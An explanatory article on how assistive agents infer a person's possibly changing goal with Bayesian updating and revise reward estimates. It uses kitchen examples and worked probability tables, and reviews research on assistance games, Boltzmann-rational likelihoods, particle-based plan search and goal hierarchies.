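# Inferring Changing Human Goals with Bayesian Updating and Revising an Agent's Reward Function

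## The problem: helping someone whose goal is hidden and may change

Goal inference is the task of working out from someone's actions what they are trying to achieve. An artificial agent that assists a person, such as a kitchen robot or a program that opens files, has to do this because people rarely state a goal in full and do not always keep to it. In one well-developed approach, the agent assigns a probability to each goal the person might have, updates those probabilities by Bayes' rule as the person acts, and uses them to score its own options.

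Suppose a kitchen helper is watching someone cook but hasn't been told what is for dinner. The cook chops carrots, which fits a salad about as well as a stew, and then lifts a stockpot onto the stove. The helper observes this and updates its belief, meaning its current probability for each dish, so that stew becomes more likely and salad less likely. It then revises its reward function, the rule that scores its possible next actions, so that fetching stock scores higher than washing lettuce. It fetches the stock, and repeats these steps each time the cook does something new.

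In *I've Changed My Mind*, Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2025) built a kitchen of this kind with up to 30 recipes and let the person switch dishes partway through. In their opening example, a cook who seemed to be making a salad picks up chocolate. A helper that looks for one dish to explain everything it has seen will do badly at that point.

### States, actions and rewards

The usual model for such a problem is the Markov decision process (MDP), which describes acting step by step in an uncertain world. A state is everything that matters for what happens next, such as which vegetables are chopped, what is on the burners, and how much counter is free. An action is something the agent can do in a state, such as fetching stock. A transition function gives the probability of each next state. "Markov" means that this probability depends only on the present state and action. A reward function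 scores states or actions. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state, and solving the MDP means finding the policy with the highest expected sum of rewards.

Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, describe a head chef's job in terms of states and actions. The state covers the kitchen staff, ingredients, burners and ovens, and the actions include delegating tasks and allocating equipment to dishes. They point out that sending a line cook for two raw eggs helps with both a frittata and a soufflé. Because one action can serve several goals, watching someone seldom reveals straight away what they want.

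Each candidate goal g has its own reward function, R_g. In the same kitchen, peeling potatoes earns reward under R_stew and none under R_salad. If the assistant knew g, it would have an ordinary MDP to solve. *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* (Fern, Natarajan and colleagues, 2014) describes the assistant's problem as a hidden-goal MDP, which is a collection of MDPs, one per goal, that share the same states. The assistant is in one of them but cannot see which. Its policy therefore has to use the whole history, not just the current state, because actions that point to different dishes can leave the kitchen in the same state.

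### Prior, likelihood and posterior

What the helper can see is behaviour, and Bayes' rule turns behaviour into probabilities for goals:

$$P(g \mid \text{actions}) \propto P(\text{actions} \mid g)\, P(g)$$

P(g) is the prior, the probability of each goal before the new observation. P(actions | g) is the likelihood, the probability that the person would behave this way if g were the goal. The left-hand side is the posterior. After rescaling so that the probabilities sum to one, the posterior is the helper's belief, and it serves as the prior for whatever the cook does next. With made-up numbers for three dishes, two updates look like this:

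| | Salad | Stew | Cake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Likelihood of chopping carrots | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.05 |
| Posterior after the carrots | 0.61 | 0.36 | 0.03 |
| Likelihood of taking out a stockpot | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.02 |
| Posterior after the stockpot | 0.08 | 0.92 | under 0.01 |

Seeing the person chop carrots nearly rules out cake but leaves the odds of salad against stew unchanged at five to three, because chopping carrots is equally likely for both dishes. The stockpot then makes stew the likely goal. Omelette is not in the table because it lies outside the hypothesis space, the set of goals to which the helper gives any probability. Its probability would stay at zero even if the person started beating eggs.

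The likelihoods usually come from assuming that the person is noisily rational, which means they choose better actions more often but not always. The agent then uses its belief to choose actions by their expected reward, which is the average of R_salad, R_stew and R_cake, each weighted by the probability the agent assigns to that goal.

### Assistance games

An assistance game models the person and the agent as two players who act in the same world and receive the same reward, although only the person knows what earns it. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) defines the game by a set of world states, a set of actions for each player, a transition function, a family of reward functions with one for each possible goal, a probability distribution over starting states and goals, and a discount factor that can make later rewards count for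 less. Each game begins with a state and a goal drawn from that distribution. The person sees both, but the agent sees only the state. At every step, each player acts, sees what the other did, and collects the shared reward. The rules don't require the person to teach or the agent to learn, but both are worth doing because the agent's ignorance lowers the reward they share. The paper also proves that at least one optimal pair of policies depends only on the current state and the agent's belief about the goal, so in this model the belief can replace the full history.

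### What changed: the goal, the belief or the reward function?

Suppose the cook chops carrots, takes out the stockpot and then opens a jar of lentils. The helper's belief moves from "salad or stew" to "lentil stew". Several different explanations fit those three actions.

The cook may have wanted lentil stew from the beginning, in which case the goal never changed and the actions revealed it gradually. A goal stated in speech can also become clear gradually. *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (2026) describes a person who states a broad goal and leaves a robot to infer from later actions the specific way they mean to carry it out.

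Or the cook may have started with only "something hot with these carrots" in mind and settled on lentils on seeing the jar. This is refinement, in which the goal itself becomes more specific. If we treat a goal as the set of outcomes that would satisfy it, refinement shrinks that set without adding anything to it, since every carrot and lentil stew is something hot with carrots. People often start with vague goals like this because they find out what they like partly by trying things.

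The cook may instead replace the goal, for example by giving up on a salad after noticing how cold the evening is. Some outcomes that would not have satisfied the cook before would now do so. Replacement can also be partial, as when a cook swaps beef for lentils and keeps the rest of the stew.

These stories look alike from outside, but a helper should treat past actions differently in each. If the goal was fixed, every earlier action is evidence about the present goal. If the goal was refined, the early actions are good evidence about the broad goal but no evidence about lentils, and a helper that asked "lentils or barley?" at the start would have been asking about a choice the cook had not yet made. If the goal was replaced, some of the earlier evidence is now misleading, and some of the same help is now counterproductive. Ghose and colleagues describe a mason laying bricks while a robot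 mixes cement and brings sand and water. A rainstorm sends the crew indoors to hang drywall. The water is still useful for rinsing tools, but more mortar is a nuisance. The mason can't tell the robot this because of machinery noise and hearing protection, so the robot has to infer the change from seeing someone reach for drywall screws.

A sudden change in behaviour does not always mean that a person's goal has changed. Baker and colleagues begin with the example of a woman who is walking down a street, stops, turns and runs the other way. She may have changed her mind, but she may also be taking an erratic route to the same place, or have just posted a letter and be hurrying to her next errand.

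A person's goal and the agent's belief about it can each change without the other, and it is also easy to say "the goal changed" when only the belief did. When a cook who meant to make stew all along takes out the pot, the agent changes its belief, but the cook's goal is the same as before. When a cook silently gives up on making a salad, the agent still believes that salad is the goal and keeps washing lettuce until one of the cook's actions reveals the change.

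"Revising" the agent's reward function can mean updating its estimate of what the person wants or changing the agent's own objective. Dragan (2017), in *Robot Planning with Mathematical Models of Human State and Action*, argues that a helpful robot should treat its reward function as part of the person's internal state and estimate it from what the person does. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues make a similar point: a robot that watches people in the morning can learn that they want coffee, but it should not start wanting coffee itself. Its objective should stay fixed on maximising reward for the human, and it should get better at this as it learns what that reward is. In this design, the helper's scores for stock and lettuce change with every observation, but only because its estimate of what the person wants has changed. The procedure that turns beliefs into scores stays the same, so the old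 scores can return if the stockpot turns out to be for boiling eggs for the salad.

An agent could instead overwrite its reward function, replacing R_salad with R_stew. Its next few actions might be the same either way, but after overwriting, its objective would give it no reason to check whether stew was right, since stew would be what it maximises. Skalse and Shovelain, in *Updating utility functions*, ask how to build systems that refine their own utility function over time without undesirable properties (a utility function plays the same scoring role as a reward function). In goal inference, revising the reward function normally means reweighting the candidates rather than overwriting them.

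Even an agent that tracks a change in someone's goal perfectly may still not know what to do about it. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, imagine Alice, who asks her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food for the sake of her health. Later she tells it to disregard that and help her order fast food. Alice stated both requests plainly, so there is no uncertainty about what she wants for Bayes' rule to resolve, and the assistant needs another basis for deciding which request to honour.

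### A short history

Reinforcement learning derives behaviour from a reward function. In 2000, Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* set out methods for the reverse problem, recovering the reward function behind optimal behaviour. A large set of reward functions can fit the same behaviour, a problem the paper calls degeneracy, so Ng and Russell used heuristics to pick one that separated the observed policy as much as possible from worse ones. In 2007, Ramachandran and Amir took a Bayesian approach, putting an explicit prior on rewards. This approach is more useful for a helper because it can keep both stew and salad as possible goals.

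Meanwhile, cognitive scientists were applying much the same mathematics to people. In *Bayesian models of human action understanding*, Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2005) proposed that an observer explains an action by running a model of rational behaviour in reverse, an idea now known as inverse planning.

Dewey (2011), in *Learning what to value*, made the agent uncertain about its own objective. *Value learners and wireheading* explains that the agent holds a probability distribution over utility functions, updates it from everything it has observed and done, and picks the action with the highest expected utility under the distribution it would hold after acting. The example is a drone that can deliver a sandwich to its owner's workplace or home.

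Models of assistance combined inferring a person's goal with acting to help achieve it. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, credit the assistance game to both Fern and colleagues and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues. Fern and colleagues treat the person as part of the environment, with habits the assistant can learn, while Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2016) treat the person as a player, who may choose a worse action now to give the assistant information. For years, the examples had fewer than 20 possible goals. Laidlaw and colleagues trained an assistant to help build houses in the game Minecraft, where the number of possible goals exceeds 10^400. With the assistant's help, a simulated human partner took 158 building actions instead of about 200, and more of the house was finished. Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms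 for Assistance Games*, gave the first provably efficient learning algorithms for games in which the person and the assistant interact repeatedly.

Most of this work assumes that the goal doesn't change. Fern and colleagues draw it at the start of an episode and keep it constant, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call their reward parameters "static", and Laidlaw and colleagues pick one house per episode. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, Lazarski and Fisac (2026) have the robot update its belief about the goal after every human action, but the goal itself stays fixed. Ghose and colleagues find the same assumption in most research on inferring intent during human–robot collaboration. A fixed goal makes inference simpler because all the evidence bears on one unknown. The problem is still hard. Fern and colleagues proved that even in a fully predictable world, deciding whether an assistant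 can reach a given expected reward is PSPACE-complete, and such problems are widely thought to have no fast general solution. A fixed goal is probably a close enough approximation for someone looking for a folder on a computer, but it is a much less safe assumption for someone cooking all evening.

An early exception came from psychology. In a 2009 study, Baker and colleagues showed 16 people animations of a dot moving through a maze with three marked destinations, paused them, and asked where the dot was heading. A Bayesian model with a fixed destination correlated with the answers at 0.82, a model that allowed an intermediate stop at 0.93, and a model that allowed the destination to change at 0.97. A crude rule based only on the dot's latest movement reached 0.96, so most of the animations did little to distinguish the models. The differences were clearer when another 16 people saw the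 whole path and judged where the dot had been heading at an earlier moment. The correlation was then 0.57 for the fixed destination, 0.95 for the changing one and 0.91 for the crude rule. The study could not test whether people inferred goals correctly, because the dots had no goals to check the answers against.

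## From observed behaviour to a probability for each goal

The three-dish table used made-up likelihoods. A real helper has to calculate them for each kitchen and cook, usually by planning. For each candidate goal, it works out what a person with that goal would sensibly do next and compares this with what the person did.

### The Boltzmann update

For a goal that stays fixed, the calculation has three steps.

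1. Take a candidate goal g and solve the MDP that has R_g as its reward function. The solution includes an action value, Q_g(s, a), for every action. This is the total reward a person could expect from taking action a in state s and then acting as well as possible for g.
2. Convert the action values into probabilities with the Boltzmann rule, which makes better actions exponentially more likely:

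$$P(a \mid s, g) = \frac{\exp(\beta\, Q_g(s,a))}{\sum_{a'} \exp(\beta\, Q_g(s,a'))}$$

3. Do the same for every other goal. When the person acts, use the probability of that action under each goal as its likelihood in Bayes' rule.

The sum in the denominator covers everything the person could have done instead, so passing up an option also counts as evidence. In one of Baker and colleagues' mazes, the dot moved around a wall with a gap in it. Viewers judged the destination beyond the gap less probable than when the wall was solid, because a dot heading there would have gone through the gap.

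The rationality parameter β sets how reliably the person picks the best action. At β = 0 every action is equally likely, whatever its reward, and as β grows towards infinity the person almost always picks the best action (Liu, Hamrick and colleagues, 2016, *Goal Inference Improves Objective and Perceived Performance in Human-Robot Collaboration*).

Suppose the cook is standing on a tiled kitchen floor. The fridge, where a salad would start, is two tiles west and two north. The stove, for stew, is two tiles east and two north, and the flour cupboard, for cake, is two east and two south. The cook can step north, south, east or west, and loses one point for every step until they arrive. All three places are four steps away. If the goal is stew, a step north or east has an action value of −4, while a step south or west has a value of −6 because the cook would have to undo it. With β = 2, the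 rule gives each step toward the stove a probability of 0.491 and each step away from it 0.009. With β = 0.5, the probabilities are 0.366 and 0.134.

The helper starts with a probability of one third for each dish. The cook steps north, then east, then back west:

| | Salad, β = 2 | Stew, β = 2 | Cake, β = 2 | Salad, β = 0.5 | Stew, β = 0.5 | Cake, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After north | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.16 |
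| After east | 0.02 | 0.96 | 0.02 | 0.21 | 0.58 | 0.21 |
| After west | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.16 |

Both versions of the helper favour stew after two steps, but only the high-β version is nearly certain. Its probability for stew can therefore drop further when the cook turns back. Baker and colleagues describe the same trade-off. A model with a high β fits people who take the shortest path very well and erratic people very badly, while one with a low β fits most behaviour moderately well and none of it closely.

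Because β multiplies the action values, doubling every reward has the same effect as doubling β, so β values can't be compared directly between papers that scale rewards differently. Designers can estimate β from people whose goals they already know. *End-to-end Optimization of Belief and Policy Learning in Shared Autonomy Paradigms* (2026) describes a system that helps a person steer towards a target, with an inference module calibrated on 1,968 cursor paths whose targets were known. To avoid full planning, the system scores each of the person's inputs by how far it deviates from the best input for each target. This works when the best input is to head straight for the target.

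### People who plan badly

In the table, the step west returns both beliefs to exactly what they were after the step north. Someone watching a real cook turn round might also conclude that the cook had forgotten something needed for the stew. The Boltzmann rule cannot represent this explanation. It assumes that the person has worked out the best route for their goal and makes occasional slips while following it, but people also make mistakes because they did not think far enough ahead.

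*Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a maze game in which coloured gems lie behind locked doors and each key works only once. A player who wants the blue gem uses a key on a door that leads towards it, without realising that they needed to collect two other keys first, and can no longer reach the gem. Someone who had planned the whole route would hardly ever do this, so with a high β the move counts heavily against the blue gem as the goal, even though an onlooker can see that the player wanted it.

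Their method, Sequential Inverse Plan Search, replaces the noisy actor with an imagined person who searches for a plan but stops after exploring a random number of states. The search tends to follow routes that look short, with some randomness, and it may end with only part of a plan. The person carries out that part and then plans again from there. They also replan if something unexpected happens.

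An exact posterior would require adding up the probabilities of every series of partial plans that the person might have made, which is far too many. The method instead keeps a limited collection of guesses, known as particles. Each particle pairs a goal with a partial plan for reaching it and carries a weight. When a new observation arrives, the algorithm does the following:

- It extends a particle's plan if the plan has run out or no longer fits the situation, and otherwise leaves it alone.
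- It multiplies the particle's weight by the probability of the new observation under that particle's plan.
- If a few particles hold most of the weight, it resamples, which copies the likely guesses and drops the unlikely ones.
- It can then propose changes to the survivors, such as a goal close to where the person is now, or a new plan from the moment when the guessed path and the real one diverged.

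The probability of a goal is the total weight of its particles. In the blue-gem example, some of that goal's particles contain short searches that stopped at the first door. In those plans, the player uses the key there, so these particles gain weight when the player does so. The last step in the list can restore a discarded goal if it starts to look likely again, but the method still assumes that the person had one goal throughout.

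This design also saves computation. A Boltzmann observer needs action values for every goal before it can interpret the first move, whereas Sequential Inverse Plan Search plans a few steps at a time, and only when the current plan for a guessed goal runs out. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues compared it with two Boltzmann observers. One calculated its action values by sampling states at random up to 250,000 times. The other was given the person's complete path in advance, which a live helper would not have, and concentrated on the states along it. The table gives the share of cases in which each method ranked the true goal first after three quarters of the path.

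| Domain | Possible goals | Sequential Inverse Plan Search | Boltzmann | Boltzmann, path known in advance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi | 3 | 0.67 | 0.92 | 0.86 |
| Doors, Keys & Gems | 3 | 0.74 | 0.33 | 0.80 |
| Block Words | 5 | 0.91 | 0.56 | 0.96 |
| Intrusion Detection | 20 | 0.87 | 0.05 | 1.00 |

The ordinary Boltzmann observer did best in the taxi problem, where it could plan for all 125 states. In the gem maze, with around 100,000 states, it did no better than guessing and took an average of 154 seconds per step, against 0.86 seconds for the particle method. The comparison somewhat favours the particle method, because Zhi-Xuan and colleagues generated the imperfect paths with the planner that the method assumes, using matching settings. On paths from five real people, which are a fairer test, the particle method ranked the true goal first 79% of the time in the gem maze and 73% in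 Block Words, where the goal is to stack lettered blocks into a word.

The particle method also came closer to human judgement. Eight participants watched ten paths in the gem maze, six of which involved detours or failures, and said which gem the player wanted. Their average answers correlated at 0.89 with the particle method and at 0.51 with the Boltzmann observer that was given the path in advance. In one case, the player picked up a key that suggested the yellow gem, then went back for a second key that made sense only if the player wanted the blue one. The participants and the particle method switched to blue, but the Boltzmann observer kept favouring yellow because it assigned substantial probability to players undoing their own moves by accident.

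### When only the results are visible

A helper often sees what has changed without seeing what the person did. It can still update its belief by considering each action that could have led from the old state s to the new state s′ and adding up the probabilities:

$$P(s' \mid s, g) = \sum_a P(s' \mid s, a)\, P(a \mid s, g)$$

*Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* describes this as asking how likely the person would be to reach the new state if g were their goal. If each action leads to a different state, the helper loses nothing, since it can read the action off the result. Otherwise it may lose a lot. Suppose a camera shows that the carrots are now in pieces but is too blurred to show whether the cook sliced or grated them:

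| | Salad | Stew | Cake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cook slices the carrots | 0.20 | 0.38 | 0.02 |
| Cook grates the carrots | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.38 |
| Carrots in pieces, either way | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

Seeing the cook slice the carrots would have nearly ruled out cake, and seeing the cook grate them would have nearly ruled out stew. Seeing only the carrot pieces does not change the belief about the goal.

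Robots that track movement often use a simpler version. Liu and colleagues score each position by how close it is to a destination, and make the probability of moving to that position proportional to the exponential of β times its score. This doesn't require a sum over actions, because only the new position matters when someone is walking across a room.

### Evidence left in a room

The most extreme case is a helper that arrives after the person has finished acting and sees only one state. In *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019) imagine Alice, who sends a robot to a purple door and forgets to mention the vase in its path. The robot has never seen Alice act, but it can see that the vase is intact. If Alice didn't mind breaking vases, she would probably have knocked it over by now while walking around. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*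 (2020) gives a similar example of a spotless carpet, which suggests that people have been careful not to walk on it.

To turn this into a likelihood, the robot considers every history of some length T that could have ended in the state it sees, s₀, and adds up their probabilities:

$$P(s_0 \mid g) = \sum_{\text{histories ending in } s_0} P(\text{history} \mid g)$$

The probability of each history is the product of the Boltzmann action probabilities and the transition probabilities at every step. Shah and colleagues describe a goal by a set of weights on features of the state, such as the number of broken vases. They look for the single most probable set of weights because sampling from the full posterior turned out to be slow and noisy. The robot therefore has one estimate of the reward function and no measure of how uncertain that estimate is.

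They tested the method in small grid worlds where they knew what Alice wanted. In the room with the vase, the robot went around it. In another room, two apples lay in a basket that had started out empty, and the robot began picking apples although nobody had given it a task. A third room had a battery-powered toy train. One of the two spare batteries was gone and the train was still running, so the robot inferred that Alice wanted to keep it running, and put in the other battery when the train needed it. The robot also inferred that Alice disliked batteries, since the two explanations are almost impossible to tell apart from a single state.

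The method failed when the vase stood far from any route that Alice would have taken. She would have left it intact whether or not she cared about it, so the robot learned almost nothing about her preference and broke the vase. The robot did better when it didn't know where Alice had started. It then had to consider starting points from which she would have passed the vase, so the intact vase was evidence that she cared about it.

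The inference also depends on the assumed length of the history. The longer Alice has lived with the vase without breaking it, the more she seems to care about it. But picking only two apples in 100 steps suggests that she is not very interested in apples. A robot that assumes too long a history will therefore be good at inferring what to leave alone but bad at inferring what to do.

Adding up every possible history is practical only in tiny worlds. In *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past*, Lindner, Shah and colleagues (2021) trained neural networks to sample plausible histories by running a simulation backwards from the observed state. Given a single snapshot of a simulated cheetah balancing on its front leg, including the speeds of its joints, their system learned to balance in roughly the same way, although it sometimes fell over. It needed 50 snapshots to match a jump closely.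 The histories were not much use for simple running. A method that only rewarded states resembling the snapshot scored 12,443 at running backwards, against 5,730 for the full system.

A room is evidence of what its owner wants only to the extent that the owner has been free to arrange it. Lindner and colleagues mention Bob, whose room is messy because he is too busy to clean it. A room can also reflect several goals from different times. For example, a stockpot left on the stove since yesterday is evidence about yesterday's dinner.

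### The agent's own actions are not evidence

Shah and colleagues use the state of the room when the robot arrives, before it has touched anything, as evidence. Once a helper starts to act, some of what it observes results from its own actions, and it has to separate this from what the person did.

A helper can mistakenly treat its own actions as evidence of the cook's goal. This is easy to do in models of collaboration, which often assume that the person has a joint plan covering what both of them will do. Suppose the helper thinks salad and stew are equally likely, then stands still for one step. If the cook were making stew, the joint plan would probably have the helper fetching stock, so the probability of it standing still is only 0.1. If the cook were making a salad, the helper would have little to do, so the probability is 0.8. A helper that counts its own idleness as evidence now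 favours salad by eight to one, although the cook has not done anything. After another idle step the odds are 64 to one, which gives the helper more reason to keep standing still.

Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning*, point out this problem in earlier work and correct it with the do-operator. This is the computer scientist Judea Pearl's notation for setting a variable by intervention, as opposed to observing the value it happens to take. Leaving out speech and writing a^h for the person's actions and a^r for the assistant's, an outside observer who watches both of them should calculate

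$$P(g \mid a^h, a^r) \propto P(g) \prod_t P(a^h_t, a^r_t \mid s_t, g)$$

whereas the assistant should calculate

$$P(g \mid a^h, \mathrm{do}(a^r)) \propto P(g) \prod_t P(a^h_t \mid s_t, g)$$

The second formula rightly has no term for how well the assistant's actions fit the goal, because the assistant chose them using its own policy, without knowing the person's plan. Its actions still affect the state s_t in which the person acts next, so the person's response to them is still evidence about the goal. If the assistant brings stock and the cook puts it back in the cupboard, stew becomes a less likely goal.

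The paper's assistant, CLIPS (cooperative language-guided inverse plan search), applies this rule to spoken instructions as well as actions. It assumes the person makes a joint plan with Boltzmann noise and sometimes says part of it aloud. For each possible goal, a language model estimates how likely the person would be to use those words for that part of the plan. The belief update multiplies the likelihood of the words by the likelihood of the actions. CLIPS treats β as another unknown with its own prior, so erratic behaviour can lower its estimate of β as well as change its belief about the goal.

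An assistant can resolve an ambiguous request by considering the person's actions as well as their words. In one test, a player asks for "the red key" when there are three red keys, and the route they have taken shows which gem they want and so which key they mean. In another, someone puts three plates on a table and asks for the forks and knives, and the assistant has to infer that it should bring three of each.

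Zhi-Xuan and colleagues wrote 30 such problems for a two-player version of the gem maze and 25 for VirtualHome, a household simulator. They also asked 100 people to solve maze problems, with 50 people judging each problem. For each method, the table shows the average probability it gave to the true goal and its correlation with people's average judgement of the goal in the maze.

| | True goal, maze | True goal, household | Correlation with people, maze |
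|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.67 | – | – |
| CLIPS | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.93 |
| Same method, words only | 0.55 | 0.37 | 0.74 |
| Same method, actions only | 0.31 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| GPT-4V | 0.29 | – | 0.10 |

With four gems in the maze, inferring the goal from actions alone was barely better than guessing, partly because the researchers designed problems that often stop before the player's route reveals much. With a simulated person as partner, CLIPS also reached the goal faster. The other methods that planned a complete course of help needed 1.26 to 1.68 times as many steps in the maze. GPT-4V, an OpenAI model from 2023, saw only the final frame of each animation and had no examples to learn from, so its score is a poor guide to what newer models can do. None of the comparisons included a version of CLIPS that counted its own actions as evidence, so the benefit of the do-operator is supported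 by argument but was not measured.

### Does inferring the goal help people?

An assistant could infer goals accurately but still not help, for instance if it inferred them too late. Liu and colleagues directly tested whether inferring goals helps, using 196 people recruited online. Each person shared a screen of five or six tasks with a virtual robot and tried to finish them all as fast as possible. Some tasks needed one player and others needed both at once. The person clicked on a task to move their avatar towards it, while the robot chose a task and went to it.

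Each participant played with three robots. A fixed robot made a plan at the start and kept to it unless it became unworkable. A reactive robot made a new plan each time the person reached a task. A predictive robot made a new plan while the person was still on the way to one. For half of the participants, the predictive robot received the person's choice as soon as they clicked. For the other half, it inferred the choice from the avatar's movement with the Boltzmann update.

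The reactive robot cut the average time per round by 0.52 seconds compared with the fixed one. Inferring the goal cut it by another 0.47 seconds, and knowing the goal cut it by a further 0.69. People rated the robot that inferred their goal 0.91 points higher than the reactive one on a seven-point scale covering qualities such as trust and fluency. The two players also got in each other's way less, finishing the same one-person task simultaneously 8.6% of the time with the robot that inferred goals, compared with 14.6% with the reactive one.

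The robot achieved this even though its best guess was wrong 27% of the time. Mistakes did little harm in this game because the robot could turn round as soon as the avatar's path made the destination clearer. They would do more harm in a kitchen where the helper had already cracked the eggs. The experiment was also easier than real life because the avatars followed curves the researchers had programmed, so the robot never had to interpret the movements of a human body.

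### Recent results

Researchers still measure newer methods against the Boltzmann update. Doering, Malladi and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories*, simulated people walking to one of 24 destinations and compared neural networks with a Boltzmann observer that also had data on where each person had gone before. After half of the walk, the Boltzmann observer picked the right destination 35% of the time and the best network 36%. After the whole walk, the Boltzmann observer was right 93% of the time and the best network 56%.

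These conditions suited the Boltzmann observer almost perfectly because the simulated people took nearly the shortest route, which matched its assumption. Its 35% at the halfway point is therefore close to the most that anyone could infer from half a walk and a record of past visits, so a better algorithm would not help much. The helper needs more evidence, or a way of acting well without it. Outside a simulation, someone would also have to specify by hand how people move and what they value, a weakness that Doering and colleagues see in this whole family of methods.

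*Overcoming Multi-step Complexity in Multimodal Theory-of-Mind Reasoning* (Zhang, Ouyang and colleagues, 2025) keeps the Bayesian update but uses a language model to estimate how likely each action would be for a person with a given goal, so nobody has to write down a reward function. The person may also be wrong about where things are, so the method infers beliefs and goals together. For example, someone who opens an empty cupboard may want a glass and wrongly believe there is one inside. On 600 questions about videos of people searching a simulated apartment, the method scored 81.3%, against 93.0% for human participants. Accuracy kept rising with the size of the language model up to the largest tested, which had 405 billion parameters.

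Inverse planning has also continued to match human judgement in new settings. In *A computational framework for understanding embodied plans* (2026), 60 people saw someone make a first move with building blocks and judged which of two finished arrangements the builder intended. In other trials, they saw the start and the finish and judged what the first move had been. An inverse-planning model's answers correlated with theirs at 0.88.

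All of these systems choose from a list of goals that is written beforehand or comes with the question. Fu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks*, remove this restriction for a robot arm that a person steers by hand. A language model reads a description of the scene and keeps proposing plausible goals, such as cleaning a plate once the arm has picked up a sponge. Each proposal becomes a particle, and the person's steering raises or lowers its weight through the same Bayesian update as before. If the steering fits none of the proposed goals, the robot returns full control to the person. In a study with 12 people, the system reduced the time they spent steering and left them more satisfied than earlier methods did.

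## How the belief narrows as a goal becomes more specific

The candidate goals so far have been mutually exclusive, so stew could become more probable only if salad or cake became less so. But one goal can also be a more specific version of another. Someone making a Greek salad is also making a salad, and therefore a meal. A helper can be fairly sure that the cook wants a salad but have little idea which kind.

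### Goals arranged as a tree

Picture the goals as a tree, with "a meal" at the top, "a salad" and "a soup" below it, and individual recipes at the bottom. The recipes exclude one another, so the belief in a general goal is the sum of the beliefs in its specific versions:

$$P(\text{salad} \mid \text{actions}) = \sum_{g\,\in\,\text{salads}} P(g \mid \text{actions})$$

Suppose the helper considers six equally likely recipes, three salads and three soups. The cook chops a cucumber, which has a likelihood of 0.3 under each salad and 0.05 under each soup. Multiplying these likelihoods by the prior of 1/6 gives 0.05 for each salad and about 0.008 for each soup. Dividing by the total across all six recipes, 0.175, gives the second row below. The cook then takes out feta, which has a likelihood of 0.4 under Greek salad, 0.05 under the other two salads and 0.02 under each soup.

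| | Greek salad | Each other salad | Any salad | Any soup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| After the cucumber | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.86 | 0.14 |
| After the feta | 0.78 | 0.10 | 0.98 | 0.02 |

After the cucumber, the belief in "salad" is 0.86, although no single salad recipe is above 0.29. The helper can already fetch a salad bowl, which suits all three recipes, but it has no grounds yet for choosing a dressing.

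If the designer happens to list ten salads and three soups and makes all 13 recipes equally likely, the prior probability of salad is 0.77. The designer can avoid this bias by first assigning half the probability to salad and half to soup, then dividing each half equally among the recipes in that branch.

A general goal can also compete with a more specific version of itself, if the general goal means that the person has no further preference. *Rational Inverse Reasoning* (Zandonati, Lozano-Pérez and Kaelbling, 2025) gives the example of a robot that watches someone move a mug onto a coaster, keeping it upright throughout. The action fits both the general goal of getting the mug onto the coaster and the more specific goal of also keeping it upright. But if only one in 20 of the easy ways to move the mug would keep it upright, someone who didn't care would probably have tilted it, so the observation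 favours the more specific goal by 20 to one. The robot estimates this ratio by planning many ways to get the mug onto the coaster and counting how many keep it upright.

### Hidden choices and choices not yet made

The cook may not have picked a recipe yet, but summing over recipes means assuming that the cook has picked one and that only the helper doesn't know which.

Psychologists have found that people often work out what they want while choosing. Paul Slovic's 1995 article *The construction of preference* discusses preference reversals, in which people choose one option over another but put a higher price on the one they turned down. If people simply looked up stored preferences, their answers would not depend on how the question was asked. The philosopher Michael Bratman similarly describes intentions as partial plans that people fill in as they go.

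*Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (Ma, Qu and colleagues, 2025) builds on both ideas. Its example is a shopper who starts with "buy cake ingredients", refines this to "vanilla cake for 12", adds "no dairy" after the assistant asks a question, and later names particular brands. Some of these details may have been hidden from the assistant and others undecided. A guest's dairy allergy would have been part of the goal all along, but the shopper may have settled on vanilla only when the subject came up.

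To model an undecided person, the helper lets the goal itself move down the tree. At each step, a cook who wants "a salad" may stay there or settle on one of the recipes below, but never moves back up or across to another branch. The belief update then has an extra part:

$$b_t(g) \propto P(a_t \mid s_t, g)\sum_{g'} P(g \mid g')\, b_{t-1}(g')$$

Here b_t(g) is the belief in goal g after action a_t, and P(g | g′) is the chance that the goal moves from g′ to g in one step. This chance is zero unless g is g′ or lies below it. "Salad" now has its own probability, which is the probability that the cook wants a salad but has not decided which one.

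The same actions can lead to different beliefs under the two models. Suppose the helper already knows that the cook wants one of the three salads. The cook takes lettuce from the fridge, leaves the feta that was next to it, and then gets olives from the cupboard. The probability of leaving the feta is 0.2 if the cook wants Greek salad and 0.8 if the cook wants either of the other two. The probability of getting the olives is 0.4 for Greek salad and 0.1 for each of the others.

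If the cook chose a recipe before opening the fridge, leaving the feta is evidence against Greek salad, whose probability ends up at 0.33. If the cook chose only after closing the fridge, leaving the feta is no evidence about the choice, and the olives alone raise the probability of Greek salad to 0.67. A helper that initially considers these two histories equally likely, and expects an undecided cook to leave the feta with probability 0.8, would give Greek salad a probability of 0.56.

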